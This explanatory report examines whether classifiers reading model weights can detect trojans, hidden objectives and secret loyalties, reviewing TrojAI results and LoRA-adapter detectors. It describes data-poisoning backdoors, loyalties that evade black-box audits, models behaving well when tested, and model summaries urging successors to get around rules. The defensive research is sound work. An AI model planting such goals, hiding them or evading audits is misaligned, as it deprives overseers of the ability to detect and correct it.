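# Could classifiers that read a model's weights detect hidden objectives in frontier AI models?

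## What would it mean to find a hidden objective in a model's weights?

Weight-based auditing is the attempt to predict how an AI model will behave from its weights, the numbers inside it, without relying on behavioral tests. Researchers have had some success with a narrow form of this, training classifiers to judge whether someone has planted a hidden reaction to a particular input in a neural network, even when the classifiers aren't told what the input is. A much harder question is whether the same approach could expose a hidden goal in a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

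### Weights and how training changes them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Some of the numbers in these calculations come from the input, such as a user's question in numerical form. The others, called weights or parameters, stay the same from one question to the next and are mostly stored in large matrices. A frontier model has hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, according to *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from tampering (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026).

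Developers start with random weights and run the network on examples. An algorithm measures the error in the output and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In pretraining, a language model repeats this process many times on a vast body of text, learning to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Fine-tuning is further training, usually on far less data, that adapts the model to a purpose such as answering questions or writing code. The model from which fine-tuning starts is called the base model. Subtracting its weights from those of the fine-tuned model gives the weight difference, which contains exactly what fine-tuning changed.

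Fine-tuning need not alter the original matrices at all. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a matrix W as it is and learns an addition to it:

W′ = W + s·BA

Here B is a tall, thin matrix, A is a short, wide one, and s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many. The pair is called a LoRA adapter, and an auditor who holds it has the weight difference in compact form. A matrix's singular values, which together form its spectrum, measure how strongly it acts along each of its main directions. The product BA can have at most 16 singular values above zero, however long training lasts.

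### Trojans, hidden objectives and secret loyalties

A trojan, or backdoor, is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a phrase, a visual pattern or some condition in the surrounding text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a simple backdoor in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger string and several hundred random tokens. Models with 250 such documents in their pretraining data wrote normal text until the trigger appeared and gibberish after it, but 100 documents were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, stresses that these were simple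 backdoors with low-stakes behaviours, so the 250-document figure may not apply to subtler tampering.

A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour across many situations and that the model does not disclose. Suppose a company uses a model to write the training code for its successors, and the model has acquired the goal of passing its preferences on to them. Most of its code would be good, but it would occasionally make a small change to the training data to serve that goal. No particular word would trigger these changes and no fixed output would reveal them, because the model would choose whatever action suited the situation.

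A secret loyalty is a hidden objective to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state, called the principal. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* gives the example of a model that always works to advance one person's interests and to spread the same loyalty to other powerful AI systems. Researchers differ in whether they use the term for loyalties that depend on a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne reserve "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that need no trigger. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, also count narrow loyalties, which activate only under a private condition. They trained small models to favour a certain politician under such a condition. On their usage, there is no sharp line between a narrow loyalty and an elaborate trojan.

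### The case for taking secret loyalties seriously

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Joe Kwon and colleagues argue that secret loyalties deserve research of their own. A model could be loyal to an adversary state, for example, or to an executive at an AI company. They give two reasons to think the threat is real. Researchers can already train openly available models to have loyalties that black-box auditing (prompting the model and reading its answers) does not detect. And xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model already in public use, systematically consulted Elon Musk's views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended, and the episode illustrates what a loyalty could look like in a working product without proving that anyone has planted one.

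Kwon and colleagues argue that technical work is needed because the loyalties are secret. If a company writes a preference into the public document that describes how its model should behave, customers, journalists and governments can object to it. A secret loyalty is designed to avoid such objections, so somebody has to find it first. They call the problem addressable because a loyalty has a specific principal. An auditor can list likely principals and check whether the model treats any of them differently from comparable people or companies. No such list exists for a goal that nobody chose. The advantage shrinks if the principal is someone the auditor would not think to include.

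Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, according to its summary, sorts loyalties by how widely they activate and by how much freedom the model has in choosing its actions. It proposes five lines of research. One is to build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known bad property so that researchers can test detection methods on them. The others are to benchmark existing defences, find out which attacks are feasible, check whether backdoors survive in the classifiers used as safety monitors, and learn whether anyone can detect and remove a loyalty after training. Reading weights would belong to the last line of research.

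The threat may not be imminent. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of early 2026 lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme for an attacker, though they expected that this might change soon. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that a model may also learn something other than what the attacker meant to teach. In the best-known case of such a failure, researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code, and the models then endorsed violence and the enslavement of humans. An attacker's training could go wrong in a similar way, which would hinder the attacker but might leave an auditor looking for an objective that nobody intended.

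### Three origins, and what the auditor holds

An outsider can poison a model's training data, because much of it comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed malicious text in public code repositories, that the developer of DeepSeek R1 trained the model on it, and that users could then bypass the model's safeguards. Outsiders have little control over whether their text gets through filtering, and Banerjee and Aarne consider it unclear whether poisoning data this way could give a model an elaborate loyalty.

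Filtering out poisoned training data is a weaker defence against backdoors than it sounds. In one worked example, a model has 5 trillion parameters and is trained on 100 trillion tokens. If about 287,000 poisoned tokens are enough to create a backdoor, an attacker facing a filter that removes 99.9 per cent of the poison would need to supply 287 million, which is still only 0.00029 per cent of the data. This calculation assumes that 250 poisoned documents, the number Souly and colleagues found sufficient, would also be enough for a model several hundred times larger than any they tested.

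An insider can do more than an outsider, because an employee with access to the fine-tuning data can insert chosen examples, study the filters beforehand, or replace the finished weights. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls and justify unusual access as a business need.

Training could also produce a goal that nobody intended. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed examples of unplanned behaviour in the summaries its models write during long tasks so that a later instance can continue the work. Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia rejtélyes üzeneteket hagyott az utódainak* (2026) reports that OpenAI searched its training data and found 27 summaries in which a model urged its successor to get around the rules that applied to it. Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* describes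 a summary that contained a persona owing no obedience to companies or governments, after which the model resumed its task with no observable change in behaviour. These are isolated episodes and do not establish a lasting goal. The origins can also combine. Forethought counts misaligned AI systems among the possible attackers, since a model that helps to build its successor could plant a goal in it.

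An auditor's options depend on the material available. Someone who downloads a model may have only the final weights. If the publisher names the public base model it was trained from, the auditor can download that too and compute the weight difference. A developer auditing its own system may have the training data and all the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at successive points in training.

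The difference between the fine-tuned model's weights and the base model's is most useful against an insider who tampered with fine-tuning, because it must contain the tampering, mixed with the legitimate changes. It is far less useful against an outsider who poisoned the pretraining data, because the base model already has the trojan and the subtraction largely cancels it. Pretraining checkpoints can help narrow down when the trojan entered. An unintended goal may not come from a poisoned document, and it may have formed gradually across many checkpoints.

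Full records are also hard to keep. Banerjee and Aarne expect that saving the weights, data and settings at each training step would create major storage problems. Only the wholesale replacement of finished weights has a simple remedy that doesn't require a classifier, which is to compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights in use with that of the approved version.

### Why weights attract auditors

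Black-box auditing covers only the inputs that the auditor tries. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ possible five-token triggers, and a trojaned model can behave well on all but one of them. A capable model might also recognise a test and behave well during it. When Lamerton and Roger gave auditors no information about the principal, their fixed set of black-box techniques detected none of the planted loyalties. The ICML abstract of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* concludes that white-box auditing, which examines a model's internals, is probably needed alongside black-box auditing.

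Reading the weights might avoid this search. Together with the input and any random choices in sampling words, the weights determine everything the model produces, so its response to a trigger is already fixed in them before anyone types the trigger. An auditor can have access to all the weights, and a method that never runs the model gives it no chance to fake good behaviour.

Access to all of a model's weights is not enough to understand them. A single weight has no meaning that a person could read, and the same weight can contribute to many unrelated behaviours. Some tampering is outside the weights, such as an instruction in a concealed system prompt, the text that an operator places before the user's messages. Much white-box work also runs the model to study its activations, the intermediate values that the network computes for a given input, so it still depends on a good choice of inputs.

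### Flagging, identifying and certifying

A meta-classifier is a classifier that labels whole models, for example as "trojaned" or "clean". A weight-space classifier is a meta-classifier that uses only the models' weights. To train one, researchers need a labelled population, which is a collection of comparable models where they know whether each model has the property they want to detect.

The weakest claim an auditor could make from such a classifier is that a model looks suspect, meaning that its weights resemble those of the tampered models in the population more than those of the clean ones. This justifies a closer look, but the resemblance could have an innocent cause, such as an unusual fine-tuning dataset, and the auditor still does not know what the model would do.

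Identifying the kind of objective, for instance that the model favours a certain company, requires more than detecting that a hidden objective exists. The classifier would need examples of many kinds of objective, or a way to describe an unfamiliar one. The result would give investigators a hypothesis they could check by running the model.

A labelled population of models is not enough to certify that a model has no hidden objective, because it contains only the kinds of tampering its makers thought of. An attacker who knows the classifier can search for a method it misses, and a goal that arose by accident may resemble none of the examples.

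### Error rates

Even the weakest claim needs numbers behind it. A classifier of this sort usually gives each model a score, and the auditor picks a threshold above which to flag. Suppose that four trojaned models score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, while five clean ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.55 the auditor catches three of the four trojaned models, a detection rate of 75 per cent, and wrongly flags one of the five clean models, a false-positive rate of 20 per cent. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but lowers the detection rate to 50 per cent. (In studies of black-box audits, "detection rate" can mean something else. Lamerton and Roger use it for the share of audit conversations that expose the loyalty, not the share of models.)

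The AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The nine models above form 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the trojaned model has the higher score in 16 of them, which gives an AUC of 0.8. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.0.

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common hidden objectives are, so even a detector with a good AUC can be wrong about most of the models it flags. If a detector with a 90 per cent detection rate and a 5 per cent false-positive rate is applied to 1,010 models, 10 of which have a hidden objective, it flags 9 of those 10 and 50 of the 1,000 clean models. Only about 15 per cent of its flags are correct, and one of the 951 models it passes has a hidden objective. The same arithmetic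 applies to an audit of a single frontier model, but nobody knows what base rate to use in place of 10 in 1,010.

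## How does a classifier tell a trojaned network from its weights?

To build a meta-classifier, researchers typically train a few hundred models, plant trojans in roughly half of them, turn each model into a list of numbers, and fit a classifier that predicts from the list whether the model has a trojan. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) built an early detector of this kind, called Meta Neural Trojan Detection. Their list consisted of a model's answers to ten queries rather than anything read from its weights, and they tuned the queries together with the classifier. The detector reached an average AUC of 0.97 on image, speech, text and tabular tasks.

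Reading the weights became one of the two main approaches in TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. For each round of TrojAI, the organisers trained a set of networks, some clean and some trojaned, and published part of the set with labels. Teams used the published models to build detectors, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested on models it had withheld.

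Most teams tailored their detectors to each competition round. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) used the same simple method every time. They asked whether clean and trojaned models are linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can separate the two groups when each model is plotted as a point in a space with one dimension per weight.

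### From a file of weights to a score

The method needs models that share an architecture, meaning they have the same layers, connected in the same way, and their arrays of weights (tensors) are the same sizes. If only the last layer differs, because the models sort images into different numbers of classes, the method leaves that layer out.

Huster and colleagues write out all the tensors T₁ to Tₘ of a model end to end, always in the same order:

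x = Flatten(T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ)

The result is a single list, often with tens or hundreds of millions of entries. In every model, entry k comes from the same place in the network.

If all the models share a base model, which Huster and colleagues call the reference model, the next step is to take each model's weight difference. Then each tensor gets a common scale. With Rⱼ for the reference model's version of tensor Tⱼ, and SD for the standard deviation of the entries, the two steps together are:

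Zⱼ = (Tⱼ − Rⱼ) / SD(Tⱼ − Rⱼ)

Subtracting the reference model helps because the result is then divided by its standard deviation. Subtraction alone would not make the models any more separable, since it moves every point by the same amount and the boundary can move with them. Suppose fine-tuning made the same pattern of changes in two models, but the changes in one are three times as large because its developer used a higher learning rate. Dividing the changes by their own standard deviation makes them identical. Without the subtraction, the standard deviation would mostly reflect the pretrained weights, which are the same in both models, and the threefold difference would remain. Subtracting the reference model raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in TrojAI's round 10 and from 0.90 to 0.97 in round 15.

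The list is still far too long for a classifier trained on a few hundred examples, so Huster and colleagues shorten it in two rounds. They first fit a small classifier to each tensor separately, test it on held-out models, and keep the 25 tensors that do best. This step stops the largest tensors from crowding out the rest, since a normalisation layer with 64 weights may carry more information than a token-embedding matrix with 20 million.

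Within the chosen tensors, they then test every weight as if it were a detector on its own. Each weight k gets an AUC for how well its value alone ranks trojaned models above clean ones, and the method keeps the 1,000 weights with the highest values of

σₖ = |AUCₖ − 0.5|

A weight with an AUC of 0.1 is as useful as one with 0.9, because it is reliably lower in trojaned models.

The last step is logistic regression. It multiplies each of the 1,000 selected values by a coefficient, adds up the products, and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

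p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x now stands for the shortened list, w for the coefficients and b for a constant. Fitting means choosing w and b to minimise the average error over the N training models,

−(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

where yᵢ is 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one. This quantity is called the cross-entropy. It is small when the classifier gives high probabilities to trojaned models and low ones to clean models, and it grows very quickly for answers that are both confident and wrong. The only setting left to tune is how strongly to penalise large coefficients, and Huster and colleagues choose it by repeatedly holding out a tenth of the training models.

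A classifier's success on its training models is almost no evidence that it can detect trojans. With millions of weights and a few dozen models, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the models perfectly, even if the labels are random. Using only the weights that best distinguish clean from trojaned models does not remove the problem. Given 25 clean and 25 trojaned models and 10 million weights unrelated to trojans, more than 1,000 of those weights would have an AUC above 0.8 or below 0.2 by chance. The evidence for the method is therefore its scores on models not used to fit it.

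### Why the order of hidden units matters

The whole procedure assumes that entry k means the same thing in every model. For networks that start from random weights, it usually doesn't.

Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change a network's output. This property is called permutation symmetry. For example, a network might have one input x and two hidden units, which compute max(0, 2x) and max(0, −x), and output 3 times the first unit plus 5 times the second. Swapping the units changes the first-layer weights from (2, −1) to (−1, 2) and the second-layer weights from (3, 5) to (5, 3), but an input of 1 still gives 6, an input of −1 still gives 5, and the output for every other input is also unchanged. A layer with n hidden units has n! equivalent orderings, and training from a random start is as likely to end in one as in another.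 A classifier that compares two networks' weights position by position is therefore comparing unrelated units.

Huster and colleagues tried several remedies, and none reliably beat the crudest, which is to sort the numbers in each tensor from smallest to largest. Both versions of the toy network then become (−1, 2) and (3, 5). After sorting, entry k refers to a rank, such as the hundredth-largest weight in a layer, rather than a place in the network, so the classifier works with the distribution of the weights.

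Sorting also discards information. A third network with first-layer weights (2, −1) and second-layer weights (5, 3) has the same sorted lists as the other two, but it outputs 10 instead of 6 for an input of 1.

Sorting produced a large gain on the models of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition whose organisers trained every network from random weights. It raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for networks that classify handwritten digits, from 0.71 to 1.0 for those that sort small photographs into ten classes, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for those that recognise German traffic signs.

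When models are fine-tuned from a common source, their hidden units stay in the same positions, so sorting destroys their existing alignment. Huster and colleagues describe the resulting loss in performance as slight, but they report that in round 11 of TrojAI, sorting lowered the AUC from 0.96 to 0.94 for one architecture, from 0.98 to 0.81 for another and from 1.0 to 0.80 for a third. On the public leaderboard for the same round, the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99.

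TrojAI's reinforcement-learning rounds do not fit the pattern. Those networks also started from random weights, yet the unsorted classifier scored 1.00 in one round and 0.89 in the other, and sorting made almost no difference. Huster and colleagues don't explain why.

### Results on the competition models

The table gives the leaderboard results for Huster and colleagues' standard version, which subtracts the reference model if there is one and does not sort.

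| TrojAI round | Task | Labelled models | AUC of the linear classifier | AUC of the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 288 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 222 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

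In five of the six rounds, this simple method separated clean from trojaned models well across images, text and simulated environments, without any information about the triggers.

The exception was round 13, in which the linear classifier did little better than guessing. The organisers gave the test models different triggers from the training models and drew them from a different distribution. The classifier was also confident in its wrong answers. Its cross-entropy was 1.14, compared with 0.69 for a detector that gives every model a probability of 50 per cent. The rival that scored 0.93 used trigger inversion, which runs the model and searches for an input that makes it misbehave, so it relies much less on resemblance to earlier examples. A TrojAI team using another kind of weight analysis reached 0.75 on the same round by feeding summary statistics of each layer's weights to a classifier,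 according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

A classifier can also have a good AUC but give poor probabilities. In round 16 the linear classifier ranked models fairly well, with an AUC of 0.89, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, no better than giving every model a 50 per cent chance of being trojaned. An auditor could have used its scores to decide which models to examine first, but not as the probability that any one of them was trojaned.

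The method can still work when the trigger changes. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks from scratch on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. They used two triggers: a checkerboard, which alters the image little in total, and a watermark, which alters no single pixel by much. They trained the classifier on clean models and models with one trigger, then tested it on other clean models and models with the other trigger. With sorting, the AUC ranged from 0.83 to 1.0 over the four combinations of trigger and architecture, compared with 0.45 to 0.63 without sorting.

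So the classifier had learned something that the two kinds of trojaned model had in common. But the same people had trained all 400 networks on the same images, and both triggers worked every time. Round 13 better shows what happens when an attacker makes choices that the detector's builders didn't anticipate.

The number of labelled models also matters. Huster and colleagues found that the method generally needed about 50, although 20 were enough on Fashion-MNIST. Even 50 may not always be enough. Round 9 had 210 labelled language models, but they covered nine combinations of task and architecture, which left about 23 for each classifier, and many of the classifiers did poorly. After the organisers released the test models, Huster and colleagues could add them to the training set, which gave each classifier up to about 90, and the average AUC on a further set of models was 0.77.

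### What is the classifier detecting?

Huster and colleagues found that the size of the weights did not separate trojaned models from clean ones in round 11. Larger weights might be expected in a trojaned model because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. They measured the size of each tensor by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norms of clean and trojaned models overlapped so heavily that a simple cut-off was right half the time, no better than chance.

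They then gave the same norms, one per tensor, to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. It correctly classified 64 per cent of the models it had not seen. The norms carry some information about the trojan, but not in the way the intuition suggests, and Huster and colleagues say they have no strong justification for why these features work. The linear classifier is also unexplained to some extent. It identifies 1,000 weights that differ between the two groups, but nobody has shown what those weights do.

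Researchers do understand one kind of mark that trojans leave in a network's weights. Reese and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, studied universal trojans in image classifiers, which send every image with the trigger to a single target class. They explain that sending all these images to one class makes positive weights build up in that class's row of the final weight matrix, so the row's sum stands out from the others. A standard outlier test can detect the difference. The explanation depends on the single target class, so it doesn't cover trojans that do something else.

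Detectors can also find trojans that don't work reliably. For round 15, TrojAI's organisers set aside some question-answering models because the trigger often failed to produce the planted behaviour. When Reese and colleagues ran all the teams' detectors on these models, the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. This is encouraging for auditors, because an attacker may be satisfied with a trojan that works only occasionally. However, some of the detectors used methods other than weight analysis, so the result can't be credited to weight analysis alone.

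### The conditions behind the success

The good results came from sets of models that suited the method. Every classifier compared models of one architecture, and in the rounds with images and text those models descended from a common pretrained network. Reese and colleagues explain that a common origin helps because models fine-tuned from one source tend to end up with similar weights, so an auditor can examine what changed, whereas models trained from different random starts end up with very different weights. The organisers considered fine-tuned models so much easier to check that they trained from scratch whenever they could.

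The labelled examples also have to represent the models under test. TrojAI's analysts found that detectors of all kinds tended to overfit to the models in their round. Many still worked when the architecture or dataset changed, but were extremely sensitive to training details such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Some clean models caused false alarms because they had learned accidental shortcuts that act much like trojans, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them. The analysts call these shortcuts "natural trojans".

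Huster and colleagues repeat a conjecture that a trojan is easier to hide in a network with spare capacity, meaning more weights than its task requires. If a network needs all its weights for its ordinary task, adding a trojan compromises that task and noticeably disturbs the weights. Spare weights allow the trojan to be spread across many small changes.

Some evidence suggests that trojans are harder to detect from the weights of larger or more complex models. On the question-answering models of round 9, the classifier did worse on RoBERTa than on two less complex architectures. A TrojAI team that kept the dataset and trigger fixed also saw its accuracy fall as the models grew. Reese and colleagues advise caution about that trend because a larger model yields more features, and a classifier with more features must train on more models to avoid overfitting. The decline could therefore be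 partly due to a shortage of training examples.

The conjecture is about capacity relative to the task, so we can't tell from size alone how well a trojan would hide in a frontier model. Such a model has vastly more weights than any model in these rounds, but it also has vastly more to learn. Based on this conjecture, Huster and colleagues suggest defending against trojans by giving a model no more capacity than its task needs. They had not tested this defence, and it would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model.

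In TrojAI's final report, from January 2026, Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works, within limits. They call the linear separation of clean and trojaned models a viable approach. They say that weight analysis is fast, since a trained classifier can screen a new model without running it on any input, and that it performs best on smaller models with reference sets to compare against. On large, complex architectures, its effectiveness "degrades significantly". They consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful method in the competition, especially as the models grew, although it needs far more computation.

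Another weakness the report lists, besides the risk of evasion, is that a weight classifier flags a model without identifying the trigger. This matters for an audit because the auditor gets only a probability, whereas trigger inversion can produce an input that demonstrates the fault. Reese and colleagues list frontier models, such as those with more than seven billion parameters, among the areas that TrojAI covered only partly or not at all.

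## How well do weight-space classifiers work on language models?

Researchers who look for trojans in the weights of language models mostly examine LoRA adapters rather than whole models. An adapter stores the fine-tuning change, ΔW = BA, separately from the base model's weights, so a classifier can read the change without first subtracting those weights. If the same change were merged into a model with 7 billion parameters, it would be small relative to the pretrained weights and hard to pick out.

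Adapters also suit these methods because they take little compute to train, so researchers can make thousands with known labels, and because the reordering problem does not arise among adapters for the same base model. Adapters also pose a practical threat. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports that public hubs host hundreds of thousands of user-uploaded adapters, and that people often deploy them after little more than a quick check.

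The stored matrices B and A are a poor input by themselves because many different pairs have the same product. For example, doubling B and halving A changes every number in the file but not the model's behaviour. Detectors therefore usually work from the product BA or its singular values.

### The shape of an update

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, start from a simple theory. A trojan maps a trigger to a response, which is a much simpler task than following instructions or solving mathematics problems. Learning it should therefore push the weights strongly in one direction, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of the update should show this. Three features measure how unequal the singular values are:

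Concentration: C = σ₁ / Σσᵢ

Stable rank: r = Σσᵢ² / σ₁²

Entropy: H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ

Suppose one update has singular values (10, 1, 1, 1) and another has (5, 5, 5, 5).

| Feature | (10, 1, 1, 1) | (5, 5, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 10/13 ≈ 0.77 | 5/20 = 0.25 |
| Stable rank | 103/100 = 1.03 | 100/25 = 4 |
| Entropy | 0.79 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| Frobenius norm | √103 ≈ 10.1 | √100 = 10 |

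The two updates are almost the same size by Frobenius norm, but the first acts almost entirely in one direction and the second acts equally in four. According to the theory, the first looks more like a trojan.

Singular values don't capture the directions of a weight update, so two updates with different effects can have identical spectra. An update for a harmless task that needs one strong change could therefore look like a trojan.

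### Three detectors and a shared benchmark

Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which lets the model draw on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The attention block uses four large matrices, called the query, key, value and output projections. The block has many heads that work in parallel, each with its own rows of the query and value matrices.

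*PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced a detector that uses the raw weight updates from parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), the family of methods that includes LoRA. The detector stacks the updates to the query and value matrices from every layer and passes them to a convolutional network, a type of classifier common in image recognition. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers and 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the stack contains about 1.07 billion numbers.

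In the first version of their paper, from February 2026, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use only layer 21. They add together the updates to its four attention matrices and reduce the sum to five statistics: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, concentration, entropy and kurtosis (how much of the change lies in a few extreme entries). They compare each statistic with its average over 400 clean adapters and combine the five using logistic regression.

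They built the detector from those 400 clean adapters and 100 trojaned ones, all for Llama-3.2-3B. A rare word triggered half of the trojans, and a phrase or pattern triggered the other half. On a test set of 50 clean and 50 trojaned adapters, the detector caught 48 trojans and wrongly flagged one clean adapter, an accuracy of 97 per cent.

This test favoured the detector. According to the paper, every adapter targeted layer 21, so the trojan was probably confined to the layer that the detector examines. One false alarm in 50 is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 10 per cent, which would produce too many false alarms for anyone screening a public hub to handle. The paper's worked example also gives inconsistent figures for one trojaned adapter. A largest singular value of 8.5 and a Frobenius norm of 12.3 imply a concentration of at most 0.49, but the example gives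 0.92.

In a later version, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues computed the five statistics separately for each of the four matrices instead of adding the matrices together, because the most informative statistic and matrix varied between base models. They also added Qwen and Gemma models and report perfect separation of clean and trojaned adapters in all three families.

They could sometimes read the planted response as well, by listing the 20 tokens that the strongest direction in the update to Llama's output matrix promoted most. When 5 per cent of the training examples were poisoned, a token from the planted "HACK" response ranked about fifth on average. At 1 per cent, it was usually missing from the list. An auditor could learn a good deal about a strong trojan this way, but only if its response is the same few tokens every time.

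*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) uses more than a handful of statistics but less than the raw updates. For each attention head in each layer, it takes the query update, the value update and their sum, and computes 16 statistics of the singular values of each: the eight largest values, the three features defined above, and five other measures of the spectrum's size and shape. For Llama-2-7B, that makes 32 layers × 32 heads × 3 updates × 16 statistics, or 49,152 numbers, about 22,000 times fewer than PEFTGuard uses. Logistic regression turns these numbers into a score.

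They never have to build the large matrices. If B now stands for the rows that belong to one head, they factor it as B = QR and the transpose of A as Aᵀ = PS, where the columns of Q and P are perpendicular and of length one. Then

ΔW = BA = Q(RSᵀ)Pᵀ

Multiplying by Q and Pᵀ does not change the non-zero singular values, so we can compute them from RSᵀ, which is only 16 × 16 for a rank-16 adapter.

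Pitzalis and colleagues tested all three designs on PADBench, a collection of 13,300 clean and trojaned adapters released with PEFTGuard. The adapters belong to five base models, the largest of which is Llama-2-13B. Their tasks include classifying film reviews and news articles, answering questions and following instructions. On the classification tasks, most of the trojans come from four attacks. The trigger is a fixed sentence in InsertSent, rare words in RIPPLE, a particular grammatical structure in Syntactic, and a writing style in StyleBkd. PADBench provides only the query and value weights.

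### Familiar attacks and new ones

Z-PEFT classifies adapters almost perfectly when they come from the same mix of attacks, tasks and adapter types as its training adapters. Its AUC was 0.9986 on Llama-2-7B and ranged from 0.991 to 1.0 on the other four base models.

An auditor will rarely know the attack in advance, so Pitzalis and colleagues repeatedly left one kind of adapter out of the training set and tested the detector on that kind. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B.

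| What was new to the detector | AUC of Z-PEFT |
|---|---|
| Nothing except the individual adapters | 0.9986 |
| One of the four attacks on the news task | 0.94 on average |
| The adapter's rank | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| A close relative of the LoRA variants in training | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| The Alpaca attack on an instruction-following model | 0.635 |
| AdaLoRA, a less similar variant | 0.26 |

Z-PEFT separated clean Alpaca adapters from trojaned ones perfectly when its training set included Alpaca adapters, so the attack does leave a mark in the weights. A classifier trained only on other attacks could not recognise that mark, even though one of those attacks, called Hard, uses the same dataset.

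The detector did worse than chance on AdaLoRA adapters. Its AUC was 0.26, meaning that it ranked the clean adapter above the trojaned one in 74 per cent of pairs. Reversing the scores would have raised the AUC to 0.74, but an auditor without labelled AdaLoRA adapters would have had no reason to do so. AdaLoRA decides during training how many directions to give each matrix, which alters the spectrum that Z-PEFT measures. When the training set included AdaLoRA adapters, the AUC was again 1.0.

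Even among the four attacks on the news task, a detector's success depends on how closely the new attack resembles those it was trained on. When Pitzalis and colleagues trained Z-PEFT on one attack and tested it on another, its AUC ranged from 0.60 (trained on Syntactic, tested on RIPPLE) to almost 1.0 (trained on StyleBkd, tested on Syntactic). Training on three attacks gave an average AUC of 0.94 on the fourth. Training on the best single attack for each target did at least as well on average, but an auditor who doesn't know the target can't tell which attack that is.

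A larger and more varied training set did not always produce a more general detector either. The AUC on the unseen Syntactic attack fell from 0.91 to 0.88 when the training set also covered other datasets, adapter types and ranks. For Hard adapters of rank 256, the AUC was 0.9999 after training only on Hard adapters of other ranks, but 0.89 after training on the whole mixture.

Part of the reason may be that there is no single signature to learn. Pitzalis and colleagues measured how much each statistic contributed to the detector's scores and found that it relied mainly on concentration and kurtosis for RIPPLE and on stable rank for AdaLoRA. The evidence was also spread over many layers and heads. They warn that these measurements describe the classifier and do not show that a trojan causes any particular spectral property.

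### How fair was the comparison?

When one news attack was left out of training, Z-PEFT had an average AUC of 0.94 and PEFTGuard had 0.84. The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had 0.47, about the same as guessing. That result is for the first version of the detector, which uses five statistics from layer 21, not the later version, which treats the matrices separately.

New attacks alone cannot explain this failure, because the detector also scored poorly when Pitzalis and colleagues trained and tested it on the same attack. It scored 0.45 on RIPPLE, 0.41 on Syntactic and 0.64 on StyleBkd. The detector uses only five numbers from one layer, which evidently provide little information about adapters whose trojans can be anywhere in the model. Its 97 per cent accuracy came from tests on a different base model, with different attacks and adapters that targeted the layer it examined.

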